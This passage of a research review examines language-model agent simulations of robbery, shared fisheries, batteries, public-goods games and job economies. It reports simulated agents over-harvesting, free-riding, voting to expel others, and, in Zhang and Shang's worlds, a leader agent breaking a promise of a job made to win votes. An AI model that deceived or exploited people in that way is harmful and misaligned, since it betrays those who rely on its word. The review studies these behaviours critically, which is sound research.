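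An agent that concedes a robbery becomes the robber's subordinate, and the prompts give it no way to leave. The superior may take any amount of its land or food. In return, according to the prompt, the superior will punish outsiders who rob the subordinate and group members who cheat it in a trade. This protection is limited because punishing is not one of the four actions, so a superior could retaliate only by robbing the offender. If the superior later concedes to another agent, its whole group passes to the new superior.

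Under these rules, the number of independent agents can fall but never rise. It starts at nine and drops by one each time an independent agent concedes to another, so eight such concessions produce a single ruler. In the run that took 21 days, the agents performed about 190 actions, and most of the early ones were robberies. As long as independent agents keep robbing one another and sometimes concede, a single ruler will eventually emerge, even if the agents choose their actions at random.

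The rules also account for some of the peace. A subordinate may not act against its superior or anyone outside its group, so it has fewer possible victims. It must also accept every robbery and trade that its superior initiates, which makes resisted robberies rarer and accepted trades more common even if no agent has changed its approach. Dai and colleagues also count actions, not goods. A ruler that robbed its subordinates every day would add only one robbery to every nine actions, or 11%, even though it could take everything they had.

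### Learning, rules or a script from Hobbes

Dai and colleagues varied the settings, with three runs for each change.

| Setting | Baseline | Variations | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Last 30 events | 20 events, 10 events, one day | A ruler took over 90 days on average to emerge with shortened memory, with the largest change at one day |
| Population | 9 agents | 5 and 15 agents | No strong effect |
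| Randomness of output | Same for every agent | More or less random, varying by agent | Less random agents robbed and resisted more, and a ruler emerged late or not at all |
| Memory at a change of rank | Kept | Erased | The rise in accepted trades was 1.54 times the baseline's |

The memory result may come from the prompt rather than from agents learning through repeated robberies that resistance is futile. The prompt instructs a robbed agent to give in only after having "lost many times to this agent". An agent that remembers a single day can hardly recall many losses, so it resists, as instructed. Dai and colleagues note that the result fits the prompt. They also describe it inconsistently, reporting in one place that rulers emerged after 90 days and in another that one-day memory prevented a ruler altogether.

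The paper's second piece of evidence for learning is that agents waited longer before robbing again if their last victim had resisted than if it had conceded, a statistically significant difference. The rules may partly explain this too, because a victim that concedes becomes a subordinate and can never resist again, which makes the next robbery easier. The prompt also includes an instruction to rob more if robbing has proved more effective than farming. A better sign of learning is that agents with longer memories farmed slightly more before anyone had conceded, though the correlation was weak. They may have been reading the size of past harvests in their logs.

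The randomness result is some evidence that the model was not simply retelling Hobbes. The Top P setting restricts the model to its most likely next words, keeping just enough of them to reach a chosen total probability. With Top P at about 0.5, the agents only robbed and resisted. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had been reciting the story of the social contract, a sovereign should have emerged sooner when the model was restricted to its most likely words.

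The baseline suggests a reason. If the model gives "rob" a probability of around 60% on a typical day, a Top P of 0.5 removes all other actions, so the agent always robs. Likewise, an agent that usually resists will always resist. Since no agent concedes, none comes to rule the others. Peace in the baseline would then have depended on the model's less likely answers. Dai and colleagues, who had assumed that likelier answers are more intelligent, instead infer that farming and trading appeal less to rational actors, although the first-day sums for food suggest the opposite.

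The model also had little need to recall Hobbes, because the prompts are full of his vocabulary, including glory, violent death, pleasures of the mind and the commonwealth. *Leviathan* (1651) distinguishes a commonwealth that people agree to found from one that a conqueror acquires when the defeated submit out of fear, and Artificial Leviathan has rules only for the second kind.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, criticised another simulation for both problems, the hard-coded outcome and the familiar script. Its agents met in pairs and seemed to settle spontaneously on shared words, but the program cut each agent's vocabulary to the last word that had matched, which favoured agreement whatever the model did. When Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 language models, most identified it as a coordination game and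 gave the best move.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 experiments with simulated societies, found that 50.6% of prompts imposed constraints that settled the outcome in advance. By the audit's standards, researchers may make agents selfish if they are studying how selfish individuals behave, so the self-centered agents in *Artificial Leviathan* are defensible. It is harder to defend telling those agents when to give in, because Dai and colleagues set out to observe submission.

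The variations show that the rise of a ruler depends on memory and some randomness, but not on having exactly nine agents or on the particular distribution of their traits. Dai and colleagues don't report a version in which subordinates can leave, or one with random agents under the same rules. These would show how much of the result comes from the language model. On the present evidence, the robbery rule and the advice about conceding explain most of the shift to peace, and learning explains at most a small part.

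### Trade and conquest without language models

A protector can also come to dominate a simulated society that has no prompts. Richards, Cowser and colleagues simulate players who gain wealth by exchange or conquest in *Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents* (2026), a paper from the AI conference AAAI. None of the players is a language model. Institutions such as governments follow scripted rules on taxes, punishment and redistribution. Ordinary members run an algorithm that identifies the existing communities, selects one to belong to and acts to strengthen it.

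Skaggs and Crandall fitted 100 versions of this algorithm to human play in *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics* (2025), but cautioned that other groups of people may have very different norms. Richards and colleagues then tuned the fitted versions further, favouring those that made their players richer. They avoided language models because they considered them poor at optimizing economic outcomes. That judgement was about models from 2025 or earlier and has quickly become outdated.

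In each round, a player divides its tokens among keeping, giving and attacking. Keeping tokens maintains and defends the player's own wealth, giving them makes another player richer, and attacking with them steals wealth. Tokens from wealthy players have more effect. This is much closer to the production-appropriation model than Artificial Leviathan is, because players split a budget between creating, guarding and seizing wealth.

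Richards and colleagues first gave 20 players a ready-made government and searched for the rules that best met various goals. When all players started equally rich, the governments that served citizens best held at most 3% of society's wealth. When four of the 20 were thieves who conspired against the weakest, the best governments held 27% to 31%. When wealth was as unequal as in Great Britain, a government designed to balance wealth and equality raised total wealth by 38% compared with no government, but the richest players ended up worse off.

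In later experiments, players could join one of two institutions or neither. Players started with unequal wealth, and each run lasted 80 rounds. In the table, growth is the factor by which wealth increased, and the Gini index measures inequality, from 0 for perfect equality to 1.

| Institutions on offer | Share of players joining each | Joining neither | Growth | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
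| None | – | – | 43.9 | 0.723 |
| Higher fees or lower fees | 59% and 17% | 24% | 67.7 | 0.613 |
| More vengeful or less vengeful | 47% and 18% | 35% | 68.1 | 0.639 |
| Extractive or not extractive | 87% and 8% | 5% | 71.6 | 0.653 |

The extractive institution attacks non-members without provocation. Players joined it because staying outside was dangerous. Once nearly everyone had joined, it had almost nobody left to rob, and the society grew richer than under any other pair of institutions that Richards and colleagues tested. They compare this with research on eastern Congo and Iraq, where governments grew out of extractive organisations.

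This world closely resembles the one in Artificial Leviathan, since in both the robber becomes the protector and robbery declines as its victims join. But here nobody told the players when to submit. They joined because the tuning favoured whatever made them richer, and membership made them richer. The institutions also had real means of punishment. In one run, a member of one institution attacked a member of the other, whose institution struck back, and the two went to war.

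The outcome also depended on which institution became strong first. When another institution already held power, it punished the extractive one for attacking its members, and the extractive one never grew strong. Artificial Leviathan has no comparable case, because all its agents start independent, with equal land and food.

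## Shared resources that agents can use up

The takers described so far all needed a victim to rob, kill or conquer. Over-harvesting a shared resource is also a kind of taking, but it involves no attack. In a shared lake, for example, nobody owns the fish until someone catches them, but those left in the water would breed. An extra ton caught this month therefore leaves fewer fish next month for every boat, including the one that caught it.

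An early survival game made water scarce but gave the players no shared stock to deplete. *ALYMPICS* (Mao, Cai and colleagues, 2023) placed five copies of GPT-4 in a town with a 20-day drought. Each day the players bid for water in a sealed auction, and the program served the highest bidders until too little was left to meet anyone's needs. A player who went without water for n days in a row lost n health points on the nth day. Everyone started with 8 points, so a player who never won an auction died on day 4. In the driest setting, the town received 10 to 20 units a day against a combined need of 50, and the two players with the lowest incomes each survived only one game in ten. Each day's supply was random and did not depend on what the players had done, so they could neither conserve water for later days nor deplete it.

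### The lake in GovSim

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, made the supply depend on what the agents had left behind. Their simulation, GovSim, has three scenarios with the same arithmetic: a lake full of fish, a pasture for sheep and a river that factories pollute. Five agents share the lake, which holds at most 100 tons of fish, and each month goes as follows:

1. Each agent privately picks a catch between 0 and 100 tons.
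2. The program removes the fish. If the agents want more than there is, it hands out the fish unit by unit to randomly chosen agents who still want more.
3. A moderator announces everyone's catch, and the agents talk in a group chat.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months. The prompt explains how the fish reproduce and gives each agent the goal of earning as much as it can over many months.

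Because the handout in step 2 is random, an agent gains nothing by asking for more once the lake is overdrawn. An agent that asks for 100 tons can expect no more than one that asks for 30. This corresponds to a decisiveness of 0 in the contest success function.

The largest sustainable catch is half the stock. If the lake holds h tons and the agents catch H tons in total, it holds 2(h − H) tons the next month, which is at least h as long as H is no more than h/2. With a full lake, the limit is 50 tons, or 10 per agent.

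Now suppose that one agent, Luke, catches 11 tons while the other four catch 10 each. That leaves 49 tons, which grow to 98. The agents have to leave 50 tons in the water for the lake to fill again, so they can catch only 48 tons next time instead of 50. If all five share this 2-ton cut equally, each gives up 0.4 tons, which leaves Luke 0.6 tons ahead and the other four a combined 1.6 tons behind. If all five take an extra ton, however, each gains 1 ton and later has to give up 2.

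An agent that stops at 10 tons gives up 0.6 tons. If it does so knowingly, its reluctance κ could be put at at least 0.6. But it may not have calculated the loss, or it may have held back for fear that the others would copy it.

If nobody cuts back afterwards, the lake's shortfall compounds. When the group takes e tons more than 50 each month, a lake that is d tons short of full one month is 2d + 2e tons short the next.

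| Stock at the start of month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent catches 11 tons, the rest 10 | 100 | 98 | 94 | 86 | 70 | 38 |
| All five catch 11 tons | 100 | 90 | 70 | 30 | – | – |

In the first row, one agent taking an extra ton a month empties the lake in month 6, when the agents try to take 51 tons and only 38 are left. When all five take an extra ton a month, the lake is empty in month 4.

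Even a selfish agent has reason to avoid this. If five agents each take 10 tons a month, they catch 120 tons each over the year, compared with 20 each if they empty the lake in the first month. One agent could also wait for the others to take their 10 tons and then take the remaining 60. But it would prefer 60 tons now to 10 tons a month indefinitely only if it valued next month's fish at less than five sixths of this month's.

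So a collapse needs further explanation. The agents may be greedy and short-sighted, they may be unable to work out the sustainable catch, or they may distrust one another. An agent that expects each of the others to take 20 tons has little to gain by leaving fish for them. Telling agents the sustainable catch should prevent miscalculation, but not greed or distrust. Letting them talk and setting binding limits should help with distrust, but wouldn't make them less greedy.

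### Results from 2024 to 2026

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in the three scenarios, with five runs for each combination. The resource collapsed in 43 of the 45 combinations.

| Model | Lake | Pasture | River | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
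| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| All others | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table shows the share of runs in which the resource lasted 12 months. The count of 43 failures is strict, since it includes Claude 3 Opus in the pasture, which succeeded in four of five runs. Still, no model averaged above 54%, and most of the failing models used up the resource in the first month. The first discussion comes after the first harvest, so these agents never had a chance to negotiate.

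The three scenarios have identical arithmetic, yet GPT-4-turbo preserved the lake every time but never preserved the pasture. Greed alone should affect both scenarios equally, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier because it involves only fish, whereas a shepherd has to keep track of both sheep and grass. This explanation fits most of the models but not Claude 3 Opus, which did better in the pasture.

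Later work has largely confirmed these results for the same models and found that some newer and smaller models can also preserve the resource. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the lake simulation three times per model. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o again preserved the lake, while the weaker models again didn't. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, also preserved it, and its agents caught 119.4 tons each, almost the maximum. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that a model with only 14 billion parameters could sustain the resource after training on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In 2024, Llama-3-70B, which is five times as large, had used up the resource in the first month of every run.

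*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) is the broadest test of newer models. It covers eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs each. With a lake of the usual size, 72.5% of the runs lasted all 12 rounds, and 52.5% did so without any agent starving. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2024, because Rehm's agents each need 7 units a round to stay in the game. Five agents that catch just what they need take 35 units, well below the limit of 50, so they can preserve the lake without knowing the limit. That makes it more surprising that over a quarter of the runs ended early. Rehm didn't test the strongest models of 2026, which may well do better.

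### Failure to work out the sustainable catch

The best evidence that weaker models miscalculate is that they do better when told how much they can sustainably take. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, which the program calculated from the current stock. On average, the resource then lasted four months longer and each agent harvested 29 more units. Claude 3 Haiku went from preserving the lake in none of its five runs to all five. GPT-4o-mini improved in the same way in Curvo and colleagues' tests.

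Piatti and colleagues call this universalization, after the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. The hint combines a moral idea with the result of a calculation, and Silverio et al. tried to separate the two. They found that most of the improvement came from the number, and that prompts with explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones. Knowing the number 10 would make little difference to an agent trying to take as much as it could, or to one that distrusted its neighbours, since the hint doesn't mention what they will do. So miscalculation was probably the main problem in the models that the hint helped. Some may have copied the number without understanding it, but a greedy agent wouldn't do that either.

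Once it had the hint, Llama-3-70B preserved the lake and the river in every run, but it still used up the pasture in the first month.

Piatti and colleagues also gave the models short test problems, 150 for each of four skills. Models that more often picked a sustainable harvest on these problems lasted longer in the simulation, and this skill accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time, but no model picked a sustainable harvest more than 30% of the time. The correlation is weak evidence about causes, since stronger models tend to be better at everything. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, compared models more fairly, by matching them on size, and found that those trained for reasoning did better and that older models depended more on explicit limits.

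But arithmetic can't fully explain the failures, because some models that failed at the lake succeeded at the same calculation in another setting. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fish with trash that piles up in a shared house until the agents can no longer live there. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B, which had all emptied the lake within two months, now lasted the full 12 months without a hint. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the agents tried harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. They also found that the agents discussed taking turns, which never happened at the lake, and attribute this to the way people share chores. If so, these models did well because their training data contained a suitable routine.

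### Distrust and the value of talk

To test the effect of talk, Piatti and colleagues removed the group chat for the four best-performing models. Overuse of the resource rose by 22%. With the chat, the agents usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable catch. GPT-4-turbo classified about 54% of their messages as negotiation, 45% as sharing information, and 1% as excuses or punishment.

Talk also helps agents that can't do the sum, because they can copy a neighbour who can, so this may not be evidence of distrust. Curvo and colleagues saw talk help in this way when they mixed models in one group. GPT-4o-mini typically took 20 tons in the first month, then agreed to cut back after stronger models explained the danger.

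| Group | Average survival |
|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12 months |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 months |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1 month |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 months |

Five copies of GPT-4-turbo always preserved the lake, but a group of four with one GPT-4o-mini never did (last row). This is less encouraging than the point Curvo and colleagues stress, that strong models can influence weak ones for the better.

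The arithmetic suggests that groups can collapse because they agree on a catch that only a full lake can sustain. If one agent takes 20 tons in the first month and the others take 10, the stock falls to 40 tons and recovers to 80, which can sustain a catch of only 8 tons per agent. If the group then agrees on 10 tons each, the stock falls to 60, then to 20, and the lake is empty in month 4, close to the observed 3.7 months. This can happen even if the agents trust one another and keep their agreement. Curvo and colleagues print one conversation in which a DeepSeek-V3 agent proposes this 10-ton limit and GPT-4o-mini accepts. The DeepSeek groups with one GPT-4o-mini survived because they later cut their catch further.

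Binding limits should help more than promises if distrust is the problem. In part of Rehm's experiment, the agents could write and vote on laws in the form of short computer programs, which the simulation then enforced. They most often proposed limits on catches. The share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75%, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for running six such tests. Like talk, a legal limit also gives every agent a number to follow, so this test can't separate the effect of reducing distrust from the effect of having a shared number either.

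In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of the same model act as households that share a battery, with no talk between them and no laws. Each household needs 10 kWh a night. Its own daytime surplus covers 7.25 kWh and it wants the other 2.75 kWh from the battery, for a group total of 11 kWh. The battery recharges fastest when it is half full. In the prompt, each household is asked to keep its own electricity running for as long as the simulation lasts, and warned that heavy use can reduce future capacity for everyone.

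GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept the battery healthy when it could recharge by 11 kWh or more a night. When it could recharge by at most 9.17 kWh, they drained it almost completely in 29 of 30 runs. Ignoring battery wear, the households could have held it steady by using a combined 1.83 kWh less each night, which is less than 5% of their nightly consumption.

If the households ask for more than the battery holds, the program cuts every request by the same percentage. Each household's share is then its request divided by the total requested, which is the contest success function with a decisiveness of 1. Asking for more gets a household a larger share, unlike on GovSim's lake, but no household can ask for more than it needs.

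Selfishness alone can't explain why the language models drained the battery. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested households would preserve it if they valued each round's service at 95% of the round before, but would drain it, much as the models did, if they valued it at 90%. At these rates, households value service ten rounds away at about 60% and 35% of service now, respectively.

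This resemblance doesn't mean that the models are impatient, because, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge, poor planning, a weak grasp of how the battery recharges or a failure to coordinate would produce the same behaviour. When they raised Gemini's reasoning effort, its average shortfall below the half-full level dropped from 46% to 10%. Extra reasoning gives an agent no new information about its neighbours, so poor planning or calculation probably caused much of Gemini's shortfall. The same change made no clear difference to GPT or Grok, and what went wrong with them is still unknown.

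### Greed

Piatti and colleagues also tested the effect of a greedy newcomer. Four agents fished together for three months, and then a fifth joined, prompted to want money, be willing to break rules and not care whether the lake had fish in the future. The newcomer started with a large catch but cut back after the others talked to it. The fish stock survived in all five runs, though the average catch per agent fell from 108.8 to 81 tons. In the pasture scenario, the pasture collapsed in every run with a newcomer, within about two months of its arrival. But it also collapsed in four of the five runs without one, so the newcomer may not have been the cause.

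The experiment shows that a group can sometimes restrain an agent with a greedy persona. It doesn't show how greedy the models are by default, since the greed came from the prompt. Unlike the standard prompt, the prompt for the original four agents also said that they cared about their village, so the comparison changed the prompts of both the greedy agent and the other four.

A better test for greed is a game in which players clearly gain by taking or withholding and the arithmetic is easy. In a public-goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a common fund, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among them, regardless of who contributed. Suppose there are five players and the fund doubles. If one player contributes 1 token, every player receives 0.4 tokens. The group receives 2 tokens in total, but the contributor ends up 0.6 tokens worse off. These are the numbers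 from the example of Luke's extra ton, in reverse.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that language models trained to reason at length before answering tended to free-ride in public-goods games, keeping their own tokens while benefiting from the shared fund. They also often stayed out of an institution whose members could sanction one another. This seems to conflict with GovSim, where reasoning models did better than others of their size, but both results make sense if reasoning mainly helps a model follow its own interest. A patient selfish agent does best at GovSim's lake by limiting its catch, as long as the others do too, whereas in a single round of a public-goods game it does best by contributing nothing. So a good score in GovSim doesn't by itself show that a model is reluctant to take from others.

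*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a successor to GovSim that would provide another test, because it allows one agent to take everything left in the pool. That agent has less reason to fear that others will empty the pool first, so what it leaves behind depends more on its own greed and foresight.

The donor game has no shared stock. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), agents start with 10 units and meet in random pairs. The donor in each pair gives up as much as it chooses, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Donors see some information about the recipient's reputation, so they can reward generous agents and refuse to give to stingy ones. After each generation's last round, the higher-scoring half survives into the next, and new agents receive strategies passed down from earlier ones.

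Cooperation evolved differently depending on the language model. Nothing regrows in this game and the prompt states the doubling, so these differences are unlikely to come from agents failing to find a sustainable catch. They could come from greed or from distrust, since a generous donor depends on later donors being generous too. If only the top half survives, the recipient of a gift is also a rival, so a stingy agent may be trying to stay in the game. A test of greed alone would need partners who were certain to be generous, such as scripted players that always give, and the agent would need to be told this in the prompt.

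### When the lake cannot feed everyone

In the cases so far, the lake or battery could sustainably provide enough for all the agents to live on. In the harshest version of Rehm's experiment, the lake shrinks until it holds only 56 units. The sustainable catch is then 28 units a round, which is enough for four agents, but five agents need 35.

Agents with the power to make laws sometimes proposed expelling someone. Expulsion is a form of taking, because the other four members gain by shutting out the fifth. In Rehm's main runs, which also included two milder versions of the lake, 16.9% of proposed laws would have expelled an agent named on the ballot, but only 1.6% of these passed. The refusal to expel a member contributed to starvation in the harshest version, where just one run in 40 lasted all 12 rounds without it.

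Moral scruple only partly explains the votes. Agents often wrote general rules, such as expelling anyone who met some condition, and learned whom a rule would apply to only when the program tested it. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when they applied to another agent and 3% when they applied to itself. The wording of the ballot also mattered. Rehm took one law from the simulation and had agents vote on different versions of it. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named an agent to be expelled at once, and 55% when the expulsion would come only in a later crisis.

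Rehm also tried giving the group a treasury of 100 units. The lake falls 7 units short each round, so the treasury can cover the gap for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasts. With the treasury, proposals to expel members almost disappeared. Of 40 runs, 11 lasted to the end without starvation, 10 of them with all five agents still there. The other 29 groups failed even though the treasury held enough to feed everyone, because the agents had to pass a law to share it out and keep their catches low enough for the lake to recover.

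## Simulations where agents earn their keep by working

In Rehm's simulation of a shrinking lake, five agents shared a catch that could feed only four, and they had no way to produce more fish. In other simulated economies, agents can increase the total available by working. They solve puzzles or work shifts for pay, and the program gives them no tool for stealing or attacking. Taking is harder to spot in these simulations because it looks much like ordinary business in a log. An agent can keep others out of the jobs that pay, beg for what they have earned, or hoard while they go without.

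An early example is *Project Sid* (2024), in which the company Altera placed groups of up to about a thousand agents in the video game Minecraft. In one experiment, 25 agents put about 20% of their belongings into a community chest, as a written constitution required. After a vote lowered the rate to between 5% and 10%, they put in 9%. In another experiment, a chef with a limited supply of food for four hungry characters favored those it judged to value it most. Altera acknowledged that its agents lacked robust drives such as survival, so they may have had little reason to hold on to the belongings they gave up in tax.

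### Three jobs for six agents

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, made staying in the game depend on work. Each of their 24 main worlds has six identical agents, all running on a GPT model or all on a DeepSeek model, and lasts 25 days. An agent starts with 38 units of energy. It pays 3 units a day and another 0.08 for every call to its language model. Each day brings three computer-security puzzles, which pay 14, 22 and 34 units, and an automatic checker decides whether an answer is right. Agent i's energy changes as follows:

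Eᵢ(t+1) = max[0, Eᵢ(t) − c·qᵢ − b·aᵢ + Σⱼ xᵢⱼ·yᵢⱼ·wⱼ + Σₖ (zₖᵢ − zᵢₖ)]

Here c is the price of a model call and qᵢ is the number of calls. The daily charge is b, and aᵢ is 1 when the charge applies and 0 otherwise. For each job j, xᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i gets the job, yᵢⱼ is 1 if the checker accepts its answer, and wⱼ is the pay. The last sum adds what other agents k give to agent i and subtracts what agent i gives to them. An agent whose energy reaches zero is permanently eliminated.

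The equation has no term for theft. One agent can lower another's income only through x, by getting or handing out a job the other would have done.

In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, each agent made about 23 model calls a day, which together with the daily charge cost it nearly 5 units. Six agents would therefore need about 29 units a day, and the day's three jobs paid 70 in total. But across all 12 worlds, the agents solved only 62 jobs and earned 944 units, or 79 per world, little more than one day's full pay. Given the pay rates, at least 54 of the 62 jobs must have been the easiest kind, so an agent that didn't get the day's easy job usually earned nothing. The average agent lasted 11 of the 25 days.

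Agents gave some energy away even though they had little. They made 86 transfers, averaging 1.6 units, though two of the 12 worlds had none. In 34 cases, the recipient had too little energy to cover the next daily charge. The transfer covered the shortfall in 32 of these cases, and 30 of the recipients were still alive after the charge.

Zhang and Shang contrast these worlds with one that had no jobs. Its agents sent 83 messages and elected leaders, who drew on a renewable public supply and chose the largest available pack seven times out of eight. No agent gave another anything. Zhang and Shang conclude that talk, elections and a transfer tool are not enough to produce exchange without work. A single world is weak evidence for this, because one in six of the worlds with jobs also had no transfers, so the result would not be very surprising even if jobs made no difference. All six agents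 in the jobless world dropped out because they had used up a separate quota of model calls, with energy left over. Zhang and Shang mention this to show that the agents had something to give, but it also means that a gift of energy could not have kept any agent from dropping out.

### Exclusion from work as taking

In half of the 12 worlds, the elected leader assigned the day's jobs. In the other half, agents held the same elections, but the program assigned the jobs at random and the leader was a figurehead.

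| Measure | Figurehead (6 worlds) | Leader assigns jobs (6 worlds) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest spell without work, average per world | 5.7 days | 4.2 days |
| Largest share of time in office by one agent | 45% | 55% |
| Transfers of energy | 34 | 52 |
| Loans repaid within a day | 5 | 13 |
| Promises of a job | 0 | 10 |
| Votes exchanged for a job | 0 | 3 |

Leaders with real power raised inequality by 0.085 on an index that runs from 0 towards 1 (p = 0.025). Only 10 of the 400 ways to relabel the worlds would give a difference this large, which just met the threshold Zhang and Shang had registered in advance. The index averages two Gini indexes, one for the number of jobs each agent has received and one for the energy it holds. The jobs index rose by only 0.02 and the energy index by 0.15. So leaders hardly changed how evenly jobs were spread, though they may have changed who got the easy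 ones. The energy index counts a dead agent as holding zero energy, so part of the rise could reflect which agents died and when.

Leaders also gave themselves more work than random assignment did, which comes closer to taking. Zhang and Shang's measure of self-assignment rose by 0.43 in the GPT worlds and 0.15 in the DeepSeek worlds. All six agents in a world start out identical, so another agent could on average have done the job equally well. Keeping a job therefore moves income to the leader without adding to the total. In terms of the one-turn rule, this kind of taking always succeeds and the leader gives up nothing to attempt it. The main risk is losing the next election.

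Yet the same leaders also helped production. Their worlds had 2.7 fewer days on which jobs went unassigned, and agents who were left out had a shorter wait for their next chance. A leader who keeps the easy job and promptly hands out the other two is producing and taking in a single action. Separating the two would require estimating what each agent would have earned with each job. The published totals for jobs solved and energy earned also combine the results for both kinds of leader.

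Control over jobs also let candidates offer them in return for support. In one campaign, agent A5 promised A4 one of the three jobs, with first choice of category, if A4 supported it. A5 won, gave the jobs to A2, A6 and A1, and later admitted to A4, "I made you a promise and I broke it". A5 didn't keep a job for itself either, so it gained nothing that day by withholding one from A4, though it had already gained A4's support. Of the ten promises in these worlds, leaders kept four and clearly broke one. The other five didn't meet the strict definition of a breach, which requires, among other things, that the candidate win the election. Zhang and Shang checked messages against job assignments because a text search alone also picked up requests and hypothetical offers. Across all 24 worlds, the search flagged 169 possible promises, of which 54 qualified.

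Elections could in principle restrain a leader who takes too much, by voting them out. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran a public-goods game with elected managers and found that when all agents ran on the same family of models, the first manager to win stayed in power indefinitely. Each of Zhang and Shang's worlds also ran on a single model, but the most frequent leader held office only 55% of the time.

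Programmers can also build exclusion into the simulation. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case, a public online world with tens of thousands of agents that human users could steer. An agent qualifies for a well-paid occupation only if its education score is in the top share of the population, so each agent that studies makes it harder for the rest to qualify. An AI mayor then picks among the applicants. Median wealth ranged from 26,000 coins for cleaners to almost 8 million for chief executives. Fan and colleagues state that they designed this gradient and that only the sorting of agents into jobs emerged. An agent may therefore lack a good job because of the designers' rule as much as because of competition, and its poverty doesn't show whether its rivals are reluctant to take.

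### When energy stops mattering

In four more worlds, Zhang and Shang let leaders assign jobs but made energy purely symbolic. Agents could still see their balance and give energy away, but an agent that ran out carried on as before. All 24 agents lasted the full 25 days. Transfers fell from 41 in four matched worlds to 1 in these, and gifts that kept a recipient alive fell from 12 to 0.

The apparent evidence that agents give to keep one another running comes almost entirely from two GPT worlds, which account for 39 of the 40 lost transfers and all 12 of the rescues. The DeepSeek agents had rescued nobody in the matched worlds either.

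Two other variants changed only the wording of the prompt. One removed the instruction to survive, and the other replaced political terms with neutral symbols. Transfers hardly changed, and Zhang and Shang conclude that rules and resources matter more than wording. Yet loans fell from 12 to 1 in both variants. The same two GPT worlds had produced all 12, so the fall may be due to chance. If so, chance could also partly explain why transfers collapsed when the rules changed, although the rule change is the likelier explanation.

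The four symbolic worlds still had 89 contested elections, 36 promises of a job and five exchanges of a vote for a job. Longer lives explain part of this activity. If the matched agents lived about as long as others in the main worlds, the symbolic worlds had more than twice as many agent-days for campaigning. An agent that cannot die can also go longer without work. The rise in promises came entirely from the DeepSeek worlds. But need can't have been the agents' motive for competing, because the pay bought nothing. They may have treated energy as a score, or continued the kind of scene that an election suggests.

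Agents in Zhang and Shang's worlds lost nothing by giving, yet almost none gave. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) notes that language models are far more generous than people in hypothetical games where the giver loses nothing. The prompt in such games tells the model to divide something up, whereas Zhang and Shang's agents had to think of giving on their own. The agents also had no need for gifts, because energy was purely symbolic.

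### When thinking costs energy

Agents in *The Energy Society* pay for every token they generate, a token being a word or part of a word. Each call to a model costs

C = k·T·S^α

where T is the number of tokens, including those spent on reasoning, and S is the size of the model in billions of parameters. With k = 0.015 and α = 0.5, a thousand tokens cost a model of size 4 about 30 units of energy and one of size 9 about 45. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions that pay 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on difficulty. Agents that succeed at the same job split the pay. An agent with no energy shuts down until somebody donates some.

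Five agents, each running on a different small model, played 30 rounds with 12 jobs available per round. Each agent was prompted to maximize its own energy in the competitive setting and the total energy of all agents in the cooperative setting. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Model (size) | Rounds active, competitive | Rounds active, cooperative | Earned per unit spent, competitive | Earned per unit spent, cooperative | Share of actions that were donations, cooperative |
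|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B (4) | 30.0 | 23.8 | 1.39 | 0.71 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B (4) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.13 | 0.91 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (4) | 30.0 | 28.8 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B (8) | 14.0 | 19.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (9) | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0% |

The largest model failed mainly because it was wordy. Judging by its energy use, it generated roughly 10,000 tokens a round, compared with 3,500 to 4,700 for the three small models.

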